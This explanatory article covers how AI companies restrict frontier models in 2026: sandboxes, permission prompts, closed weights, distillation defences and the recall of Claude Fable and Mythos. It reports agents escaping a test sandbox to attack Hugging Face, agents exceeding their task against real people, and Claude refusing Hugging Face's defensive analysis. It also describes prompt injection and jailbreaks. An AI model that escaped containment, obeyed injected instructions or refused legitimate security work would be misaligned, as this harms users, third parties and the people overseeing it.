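# Restrictions that remained on frontier AI after models gained tools

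## The limits on AI products and how to judge whether they hold

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In late 2026, the companies that build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, sell products in which a model can browse the web, run programs and act inside a customer's email or expense account. They also restrict what their models will do and who may use them. Some restrictions operate in the company's data centres, some on the customer's computer, and some exist only in a contract. This difference largely determines what a restriction can achieve.

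Early writers on AI safety imagined much stricter confinement. In a short 2002 dialogue by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, one speaker proposes keeping an AI in "sealed hardware" with a single communications channel to its programmers. The other replies that a machine smarter than people would talk its keepers into letting it out. Researchers came to call the idea boxing. They called a boxed system an oracle, which *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) defines as one that can affect the outside world only by answering questions over one output channel. Researchers always disagreed about whether boxing would work. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) acknowledged that it might fail against a highly intelligent system but might still help constrain more limited ones. Products then moved away from this kind of confinement. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (March 2023) announced a web browser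 and a Python interpreter for ChatGPT, along with connections to outside services such as Expedia, Slack and Zapier.

OpenAI still kept some restrictions on the plugins. The browser could send only GET requests, so it could read a website but not submit a form. The Python interpreter ran behind a firewall with no internet access, which OpenAI admitted made it less useful but thought was "the right initial tradeoff". OpenAI first released the plugins to a small group of users and developers. The companies have since loosened their restrictions considerably. Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Its engineers wrote in *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) that they would have refused this outright a year earlier.

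### One request, from the user to the model and back

Suppose a programmer types "fix the failing tests" into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, which runs on the programmer's laptop. Claude Code is the software around the model, called an *agent framework* (many writers say harness or scaffold). It supplies the tools, keeps the conversation in memory and runs the loop in which the work gets done. It sends the programmer's instruction and a list of available tools to Anthropic's servers through an *API*, an interface that lets software send requests to a model on someone else's machines.

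The model's *weights*, the learned numbers that make it up, are stored on those servers. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights to the public, which makes Claude a *closed-weight model*, and people normally use it through Anthropic's servers or a partner's. Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight model*, though they may have to accept a licence or fill in a sign-up form first.

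The servers now compute a reply. The model never runs anything itself. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, its output is a structured request that names a tool and the arguments for it, in this case a terminal command that starts the test suite. Nothing happens on the laptop until Claude Code reads the request and runs the command. Claude Code then sends the results back to the servers with the conversation so far. The next outputs might be requests to open a source file, edit it and run the tests again; Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* breaks this task into six such steps. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool request. An *agent* is a model that takes a series of actions with tools in this way, without a fixed script.

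Anthropic offers versions of web search, web fetching and code execution that run on its own servers, where the model can search and read several times before the customer receives any reply. An agent can therefore fetch the same web page from the programmer's laptop or from Anthropic's data centre, and a different party controls the machine in each case.

Limits apply all along this path. When the request arrives, the provider can check the account behind it and may have capped that account's usage. The provider may also be running a *staged release*, in which a few users get a new model first and more get it later, or a *trusted access* programme, which gives vetted users capabilities that are blocked for everyone else. The next limits are in and around the model. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and they add *safety classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check requests,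 outputs or actions and block those they judge harmful. For instance, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) described safeguards that hand queries on some topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. These safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and Anthropic conceded that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards.

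More limits apply after the reply returns to the laptop, before the framework acts on it. The framework can show a *permission prompt*, which asks the user to approve an action before it happens. (Claude Code began with these prompts and now starts most sessions with an automated check.) The framework can also refuse to open a website on a blocklist. The operating system can run the command inside a *sandbox*, an environment that restricts which files and network addresses a program can reach.

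When a tool returns a file or web page to the model, the content may contain hidden instructions. Using such instructions to try to take over an agent is called *prompt injection*. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives the example of an email in the user's inbox containing an instruction to forward the last ten messages to a stranger.

### Provider-side, user-side and legal limits

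A *provider-side limit* operates on the servers that run the model, so no setting on the user's machine can turn it off. For example, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, but organisations must apply to use Mythos. Anthropic decides which safeguards apply to each account, so a Fable customer cannot get Mythos by changing a setting.

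A *user-side limit* operates in the product or on the user's machine, and the user can often turn it off or avoid it with other software. Permission prompts are the standard example. A *legal limit* rests on a licence, a contract or a law, and no technical barrier enforces it. If the licence of an open-weight model forbids some use, the downloaded model will still run for that use, and the developer can only complain or sue.

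The name of a limit does not show whether it is provider-side or user-side. When Claude runs code in the claude.ai chat product, the sandbox is provider-side because it is a temporary container on Anthropic's own infrastructure. Claude Code's sandbox is user-side because it uses features of the operating system on the user's own computer. A limit can also be provider-side even when the user has a switch for it. OpenAI's Codex app has a toggle that reduces the model's refusals on cybersecurity work, but it only works for people whom OpenAI has already admitted to Daybreak. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* identifies Daybreak as the company's trusted-access programme for that field.

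When a company uses an AI product, "the user" may also mean either an administrator or an employee, and the administrator can fix settings that the employee cannot change. Anthropic lets organisations set Claude Code policies for their employees, and administrators of Claude Cowork, its product for general office work, can restrict which folders the agent may see. Such a limit is about as firm for the employee as one set by the provider, but the company can change it.

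User-side limits vary widely with the software a person chooses. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven agent frameworks, found that OpenAI's Codex combines an operating-system sandbox with written policies and approval steps, while Hermes and OpenCode, frameworks of comparable size, have no isolation at the operating-system level. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) compared five frameworks and likewise lists a sandbox for Codex but only permission checks inside the agent's own code for OpenCode. One reason for the difference is that a built-in sandbox is among the parts of a framework that require the most code. *Harness Engineering* also considers very light protection defensible in developer tools whose users can be trusted, though such protection makes the tools less suitable for companies or automated work.

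Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 widely used agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They found documentation of sandboxing or similar isolation for nine agents and no documented guardrails for another nine. They relied on public documents and correspondence with developers and did not test the products, so some agents may have safeguards that the index doesn't list. Seven of the 30 agents had open-source frameworks, including Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Anyone with some skill can remove a check from such a framework's code, even if the settings offer no way to turn it off.

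### Three questions to ask of a limit

Judging a limit requires knowing who enforces it, who can switch it off, what substitutes exist, and how soon a person could get one. The kind of limit gives an initial indication of who enforces it and who can switch it off. Substitutes are harder to assess because a person can replace two different things.

Some limits depend on the framework that runs the model. *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (2026) describes OpenClaw, a third-party agent framework that works with models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and others. Refusals come from whichever model the user has connected, while OpenClaw sets the permission rules. Someone who moves from Claude Code to another framework therefore loses Claude Code's prompts and sandbox. If the new framework still sends requests to Claude, they go through the same classifiers and account checks on the same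 servers.

A person can also switch to an open-weight model. By running it on their own hardware, they escape the closed model's provider-side limits, and they can retrain the weights if the model still refuses. They lose ability to the extent that open-weight models trail closed ones. The *capability lag* is the time between a closed-weight model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. It roughly caps how long a provider-side limit can keep an ability out of general reach. The lag only matters for tasks near the frontier, because restricting this year's closed model withholds very little if last year's open-weight model can already do the task.

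The index by Staufer and colleagues is only partial evidence of how many people take either route. Nearly all the agents in it relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so at the end of 2025 a limit on the servers of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google applied to most of the popular agent products. But the index included only prominent products, so we can infer little from it about a determined minority.

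### Whom a limit protects

Anthropic sorts the dangers of agents into misuse by the user, misbehaviour by the model, and attacks from outside. The sorting is useful because a limit that works against one of these may be irrelevant to another. A permission prompt lets a careful user stop an agent that is about to delete the wrong folder, but it does not protect the victim of a user who wants the agent to break into a network, because that user will click "approve". Trusted access keeps certain abilities from people whom the provider has not vetted. This protects third parties, but it does not help an ordinary customer whose agent has misread an instruction.

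Some limits protect both the user and other people. A sandbox without network access makes it harder for a hijacked agent to send the user's files to an attacker, and it also stops the agent from reaching strangers' computers. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in August 2026 that agents with internet access had gone beyond their task during a cyber test and taken sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists tighter control of internet access among the changes it made before resuming most of its evaluations.

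Some limits also serve the provider's own interests. The container behind claude.ai protects Anthropic's infrastructure, and customers from one another. The user's laptop was never exposed, because no code runs there. Usage caps ration computing power that the provider pays for.

When a limit exists to protect third parties, an easily available substitute without that limit is a serious problem, because the people the limit is meant to stop have a motive to look for one. Substitutes matter less for limits that protect the user, since a user who wants the protection can keep it. The more likely problem is that users switch the protection off because it is annoying.

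The table sets out the main limits in force in late 2026.

| Limit | What it does | Kind | Whom it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed weights | The developer withholds the weights, and customers can only send requests | Provider-side | Third parties; the developer's business |
| Staged release | A few users get a model first, more get it later | Provider-side | Third parties |
| Trusted access | Vetted users get capabilities that the provider blocks for others | Provider-side | Third parties |
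| Isolated networks | The model runs on servers with no connection to the public internet | Provider-side, though the customer may control the servers | The customer's secrets |
| Sandboxes | A closed-off environment restricts the files and addresses a program can reach | User-side on the user's machine, provider-side on the developer's servers | The user; third parties if the sandbox blocks the network; the provider if it hosts the sandbox |
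| Permission prompts | The user approves an action before the agent takes it | User-side | The user |
| Blocklists | The product refuses certain websites or tasks | User-side or provider-side, depending on where the check runs | The user; website owners and other third parties |
| Usage caps | The provider slows or stops an account after a set amount of use | Provider-side | The provider |
| Licences | Terms forbid certain uses or certain users | Legal | The developer; third parties |

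Isolated networks fit the scheme least well. The isolation counts as provider-side here because the person at the keyboard cannot turn it off, but the party in control may be a government department rather than the company that trained the model. Contracts also support most of the restrictions in the other rows. A customer who evades a usage cap has probably broken the provider's terms too, and the provider can close the account. The publisher of an open-weight model cannot do this to someone who has already downloaded the file.

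## Closed weights and access through the developer's servers

As of late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withhold the weights of their best models. OpenAI has published smaller open-weight models such as gpt-oss-20b, which people can run without an OpenAI account, but not the weights of the main models behind ChatGPT.

### Meta's change of course

Meta was for years the best-known American publisher of open weights, through its Llama models. On 8 April 2026 it announced Muse Spark but did not release the weights. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) described this as a clean break from Llama. Outsiders at first had even less access to Muse Spark than to GPT or Claude. According to Fortune (2026), it mainly powered Meta's own assistant, and only selected partners had API access. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised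 that the Muse family would later include open-source models.

Meta kept the promise within months. It upgraded the model in July (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*) and released a much smaller one in August (SiliconANGLE, *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters*, 2026). On 15 October, it made the large model's weights, which consist of 816 billion numbers called parameters, available for anyone to download (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies this model as version 1.2 of Muse Spark. Meta therefore went about six months without publishing its flagship's weights, then released those of a later version. That looks more like a delay than a switch to closed models, though nothing obliges Meta to release the next model's weights.

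### What a developer can do from its own servers

A developer that runs its own model can detect misuse that isn't apparent from a single conversation. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes a Chinese app studio that used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps. In two weeks of April, these personas talked with at least 25,000 real users, who thought they were dealing with humans. Each conversation looked like ordinary role play, and Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges Anthropic sampled, so refusals were little help. Anthropic found the operation by looking across many accounts at once, and then banned them.

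When users access a model through the developer's servers, the provider can log their requests and search the logs for patterns that no single request would reveal. However, some business customers have agreements under which the provider keeps no data, and Anthropic lists abuse of those agreements among the ways users evade its controls.

The provider can also add or change safety classifiers for every customer at once, without anyone installing an update. Anthropic did this earlier in 2026 when it strengthened the classifiers that look for attempts to copy Claude. A provider can also refuse whole groups of customers. Anthropic offers no commercial access to Claude in China, and it may demand proof of identity from an account that seems to operate from an unsupported country. Providers can use prices as a deterrent. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for requests that its most accurate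 safeguards block, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. A provider can also withdraw a model altogether, and the June 2026 recall of Claude Mythos and Fable depended on this power.

These controls work only as well as the provider can identify who is behind an account. Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of links to the ShinyHunters extortion group stole a company's API key and used it to attack other organisations for about three weeks. Resellers of access to Claude open new accounts when Anthropic closes the old ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

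Once a developer publishes the weights, it loses these powers over every copy that runs on someone else's machine. It cannot see how people use those copies or withdraw them. It can publish a safer version, but the old one still works. Some control passes to the companies that host the model. Meta named seven API platforms that offered Muse Spark Open on the day of release. Each can log its customers' use and ban them, but a banned customer can try another platform or run the model without a host. Meta advertises that two Apple desktop computers with 512 GB of memory each can run the model.

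The refusals that a developer trains into a model remain in the weights when others download them. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training for this reason and reports strong results. However, in the same announcement it points developers to software for training the model further, which can also remove the refusals.

### Theft of weights

A thief who copied a closed model's weights would have everything that a developer gives away when it publishes a model's weights. The volume of data would not stop a thief who got in. Muse Spark Open fits into a terabyte of memory, and the ShinyHunters affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from a single technology company. AI developers presumably guard their weights better than that company guarded its customer records.

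In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's own agents escaped their sandbox during a test and attacked Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reported that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and also got into OpenAI's systems, where they reached hundreds of stored secrets, a term that usually means passwords and access keys. An intruder trying to reach a model's weights would look for these.

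### Distillation

A competitor can copy much of a model's ability without stealing its weights. It can train its own model on the other model's outputs, which is called *distillation*. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. The dispute is about companies that distil another developer's model without permission, usually through fake accounts.

In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The numbers in the September report are much larger. Anthropic says it has since disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese companies, and it gives counts for five.

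| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Made Claude write out its reasoning, then trained Qwen models on it |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Passed its own customers' requests to Claude and saved some of the answers |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Did the same to some customers who used outside coding tools |
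| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Collected Claude's reasoning and had Claude clean it up for training |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Replayed its own users' sessions through Claude |

These add up to roughly 190 million exchanges. Some of the increase since February may come from better detection, and the periods differ too much to calculate a growth rate. Still, Alibaba alone peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. The other two companies relied on middlemen. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, while MiniMax used a shell company to set up a reseller of American models, apparently to collect the traffic.

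People who send requests to someone else's server have to trust the operator about which model answers and who else reads the request. Over ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests to Claude while its customers believed they were using Moonshot's own model, Kimi. One customer, who Anthropic thinks was probably connected with the Chinese military, had uploaded surveillance data about a single person, and the data ended up with an American company.

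The American government made a broader accusation in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies and states that they have extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) since at least late 2024 from models including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies go further than Anthropic by calling distillation the core of these companies' AI development rather than just a supplement.

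That conclusion deserves some caution. The advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in late September 2025, months after R1 came out, so at least some of the details are wrong. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation matters to China's AI sector. Anthropic, which supplied the best numbers, also competes with the companies it accuses.

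A little evidence comes from outside the industry and the government. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, started Kimi K3's reasoning with a short piece of reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8. Kimi's style then shifted towards Claude's, and in some cases its answer nearly matched Claude's. They treat this result as exploratory. Distillation would explain it, but so might ordinary training on the large amount of Claude's writing now on the public internet.

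However much distillation has contributed to Chinese progress, it makes closed weights a weaker restriction, because the student model gains some of the teacher's ability without the classifiers and account checks on the teacher's servers. If the student's developer publishes its weights, as several of these companies do, nobody can add those protections to the copies afterwards.

### Hidden reasoning and other countermeasures

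The most valuable material for a distiller is the reasoning a model writes before it answers, because it shows how the model divided the problem and what it tried, which the final answer leaves out. In Anthropic's test on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, a student model trained on Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4%, and one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%, 许 reported.

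OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore no longer show customers the full reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues explain that the companies send an encrypted copy of it, with either a summary or no readable text. The customer's software stores this copy and returns it with the next request, so the model can continue its reasoning and the provider doesn't have to store it. In July 2026 the researchers could still recover hidden reasoning from all three companies' models, but their methods stopped working after they reported the problem.

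Customers often post records of their agents' work online, but encryption prevented them from reading parts of these records before posting them. Panfilov and colleagues decoded 6,708 such records and found that 4.9% contained at least one sensitive item, such as a password or a personal email address. In October, *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reported a different flaw that exposed OpenAI's hidden reasoning.

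Anthropic has also stopped new API accounts from editing the earlier parts of a conversation around Claude's reasoning, which was a common way to make Claude reveal it. A two-stage classifier blocks extraction attempts, with a false alarm rate below 0.1%. Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits, and Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after an attack began.

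Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, cites early evidence that these methods have cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that the figure refers to reasoning tokens. This is a large reduction in the material distillers want most, but Anthropic can only count the extraction it notices, and distillers can still train on summaries and final answers. The 71.8% score suggests that a student can do fairly well without the full reasoning, though it doesn't show how much Claude contributed to that score.

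Distillers pay for what they use, so the defences also cost Anthropic revenue. The company says it turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. A competitor that accepts this traffic gains the revenue and undoes part of the protection. Zhipu's researchers, for example, first tried to copy the cyber abilities of Claude Fable. They gave up when Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, and moved to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because they judged the safeguards on those models to be weaker.

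The American agencies therefore want AI companies, cloud providers and resellers to share information about suspicious accounts. They also recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. If a provider flagged an ordinary customer by mistake, that customer would get worse answers and have no way to know it.

### The July 2026 dispute over open weights

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers in Washington about powerful open-weight models, Axios reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that a developer who releases weights can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. Critics including David Sacks, an AI adviser to the Trump administration, saw a danger of regulatory capture, in which rules written in the name of safety could protect the largest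 companies from competition.

Much of the industry supported open-weight models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* described a supporting letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and dozens of other companies. Google and OpenAI joined within days, though both sell mostly closed models. Anthropic did not sign. Nvidia then launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose founding members include SpaceXAI and Thinking Machines, to argue that open models help defenders. OpenAI thus appeared on both sides, saying that it favoured open models within a national framework but not explaining how the framework would work.

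Amodei is right about the mechanics, and Anthropic's September report gives some idea of how useful those powers are. A group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage used Claude in operations that targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. Closed weights didn't prevent the operations, but they let Anthropic discover them, cut the group off and share what it had learned. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, no AI company could have noticed.

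OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face while running in OpenAI's own test, so the incident shows that a developer can lose control of a model whose weights it has never released. Axios presented the attack as a live test of Amodei's argument, but it is a weak one because it provides little evidence about what happens after weights are released.

The aftermath provides better evidence, and it favours the other side. Hugging Face asked Claude Opus and Fable to help analyse the attack, and they refused much of the work because their safeguards treated studying an exploit like launching one. The company turned to a version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and got useful results. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) uses this case to argue that the guardrails on closed models can themselves harm security. (Z.ai is also one of the companies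 that Anthropic and the American agencies accuse of distilling Claude.)

The case shows that a defender may need a model that will not refuse to help, and may need it within hours. The model may not have to be open, because trusted access could meet the same need if the company had been vetted before the attack. Trusted access does less to address Nvidia's point that defenders want to run a model on their own infrastructure. But attackers can download GLM-5.2 too, and one incident is not enough to tell which side gains more from it.

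The charge of regulatory capture is hard to test because the rules in question mostly did not exist. The federal government had no detailed safety standards for American models at the time. Closed-model companies would gain from restrictions on open weights, just as Nvidia gains from every additional model that runs on its chips, but neither interest makes an argument false. Advocates of open models told Axios about a more specific worry, that if the government treats distillation as theft of intellectual property, it could end up restricting open models whose developers never copied anyone.

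Restrictions would also come too late for many models. American rules could stop companies from using or hosting a Chinese model, but they could not retrieve copies people have already downloaded. Brookings argues that penalising open weights in the United States would mainly let other countries lead in open models.

Amodei's argument best supports careful testing before release, while the developer can still withhold the weights. At present the developer makes that decision alone. Meta, for example, tested Muse Spark Open against its own safety framework and concluded that the model met the thresholds. An outside test would be a stronger check. Anthropic backed a Massachusetts bill requiring independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, while OpenAI endorsed a version without that requirement. Regular outside testing would cost a small developer proportionally more than it would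 cost Anthropic or Meta, so Sacks's concern would apply to such a requirement unless the law exempted small developers or someone else paid.

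## The staged release and government recall of Claude Mythos and Fable

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but published only a much smaller version, because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text (OpenAI, *Better language models and their implications*, 2019). It released larger versions in stages and published the full weights in November, by which time it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) explains that the gaps between releases left time to study the risks and benefits of each size.

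Anthropic also released Claude Mythos in stages in 2026, but it did not release the weights at any stage. It could therefore still withdraw the model, and withdrew it in June after an order from the US government.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said that it did not plan to make the model generally available. The model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it had already found thousands of serious zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to a program's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times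 without catching it. Mythos Preview found nearly all of these flaws without human steering. It also wrote many of the exploits, the programs that use a flaw to break in.

Attackers could use such a model as easily as defenders could, and Anthropic expected other developers to build similar ones before long. It therefore gave defenders access first, through Project Glasswing. The launch partners were eleven large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Partners were to use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

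Anthropic also planned to test new safeguards on an upcoming Opus model, where mistakes would do less harm, before applying what it learned to a Mythos-class model.

On 2 June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people.

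Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced this step, said a general release would have to wait for safeguards that neither Anthropic nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built. One week later, Anthropic released a Mythos-class model to everyone and described its safeguards as robust enough.

Anthropic probably relaxed one of its conditions for release, since it is hard to believe that the safeguards went from missing to finished in seven days. In its 2 June announcement, the company had asked for safeguards that were both strong and precise. The ones it shipped were strong but, as it admitted, too broad. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, that the company felt more confident in its guardrails and wanted to make the model available as soon as it safely could.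 Nolan also notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public just over a week earlier. This gave Anthropic a commercial reason to hurry, though nothing shows that the filing affected the release date.

### How one model became two products

On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for its Glasswing partners. Both use the same model, with different classifiers running beside it on the servers.

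Classifiers check each Fable request for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation. A separate safeguard covers some requests about building frontier AI models. If a classifier flags a request, the servers pass it to Claude Opus 4.8, which was Anthropic's next most capable model at the time, and tell the user. Anthropic lifts the cybersecurity safeguards for Glasswing partners using Mythos 5, so the full model answers their cybersecurity requests.

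A request to find a program's vulnerabilities can read the same whether the user wants to repair the program or attack it, so a classifier has to guess at the user's intentions. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company dealt with this by blocking ambiguous requests like that one, as well as clearly harmful ones, such as a request to build a chain of exploits. The classifiers also block some requests that are probably harmless but look a little like the others. Anthropic calls this last band the safety margin, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

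A wide margin catches harmful requests that the classifier has slightly misjudged. It also limits the damage from jailbreaks, because many of them unlock only one narrow behaviour, and a behaviour inside the margin is not very dangerous. Anthropic worries more about narrow jailbreaks that unlock a harmful behaviour, and most about a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a class of harmful behaviours.

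Testers had found no universal jailbreak by the launch. Anthropic reported more than 1,000 hours of attempts in a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find faults. An outside partner tried single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none. These results are good but cover the easier cases, because a developer can prepare for public techniques and a single request is a weaker test than an agent working for hours. More worryingly, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test.

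#### What the safeguards cost ordinary users

The fallback triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, so Fable worked as well as Mythos for most people. Someone who used it to write marketing plans might never notice the safeguards. But Anthropic routed most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, so a biologist who chose Fable for work often got the older model.

The rate also counts sessions rather than requests, so a session with one diverted question counts the same as one in which Opus answered everything. People who learn that Fable won't handle their subject may stop asking, which would lower the rate even though the safeguards still restrict them just as much.

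At launch, *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, noted that examples of triggered filters were already spreading online and that the filters seemed quite sensitive. In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Penn, speaking for the company, described the launch settings as "deliberately more conservative" and said she expected fewer harmless requests to trigger the fallback over time.

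Falling back to Opus 4.8 is better for users than a refusal, because Opus 4.8 is a capable model and will usually answer. The fallback is less useful to a security team in an emergency, as Hugging Face found when Opus, like Fable, refused much of the company's work.

Business customers also lost some privacy. Anthropic began requiring them to let it keep all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' clouds. It wanted the records to detect attacks spread over many requests and to identify harmless requests that its classifiers were blocking. It promised to log every time an employee looked at the data and not to train models on it.

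### The order of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a letter signed by US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

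Anthropic had no reliable way to verify a user's nationality in real time, since an email address, payment card or location doesn't establish citizenship. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's advice to clients, points out that a business customer's foreign employee might also reach the models without logging in to them, through an internal tool or an automated agent that sends requests to Anthropic. The order took effect immediately, so Anthropic cut off everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

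The recall took hours, and customers didn't have to do anything. It was possible because every request to Fable went to a server that Anthropic or one of its cloud partners controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights, as OpenAI eventually did with GPT-2, existing copies would have kept working for users of any nationality.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the practical effect of the order a kill switch. Anthropic operates the switch, but a government that can compel Anthropic can use it too. Customers of a closed model therefore depend on the provider's government as well as the provider. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*, the highest-scoring model available to users during the recall on one test of long office projects was GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Commerce Department could not have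 withdrawn.

#### Is using a model an export?

Users reached Fable through a server, which made the recall easy but the order legally doubtful. Export controls restrict the transfer of goods and technology, and a Fable user only sends a question and receives an answer. The weights, the part that most resembles a controlled technology, stay on the server.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had previously taken the opposite view. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export, provided that no technology or source code was transferred. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought the department lacked that power.

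The government could reply that access amounts to a transfer because distillers can copy some of a model's ability through ordinary access, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. People can reverse engineer a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States don't cover that version. If the possibility of laborious copying doesn't count there, it is hard to see why it should count for a model. The essay also mentions an exception for software that is already widely available. Weights that anyone can download seem to fit that exception better than Fable does, so an open-weight model may be harder to recall in law as well as in practice.

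The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but the letter applied to foreigners everywhere. A legal technology company that used Fable and had employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

The order singled out foreigners, even though the jailbreak that worried the government would work just as well for an American criminal. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published what is probably the right explanation: export control, which applies to foreigners, was the only legal tool immediately available. The department could use it quickly because an "is informed" letter to a company imposes a licence requirement at once, without public consultation.

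### What the jailbreak exposed

The jailbreak came from researchers at Amazon, which is an investor in Anthropic, one of its cloud providers and a Glasswing partner. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit the flaw.

The letter did not explain the government's concern in detail, so the reasons come mostly from officials' later statements. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a serious jailbreak and that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to Rozenshtein's summary of Sacks's account, Anthropic refused and put its consumer product ahead of safety. Sacks compared what the jailbreak enabled to a working cyber weapon.

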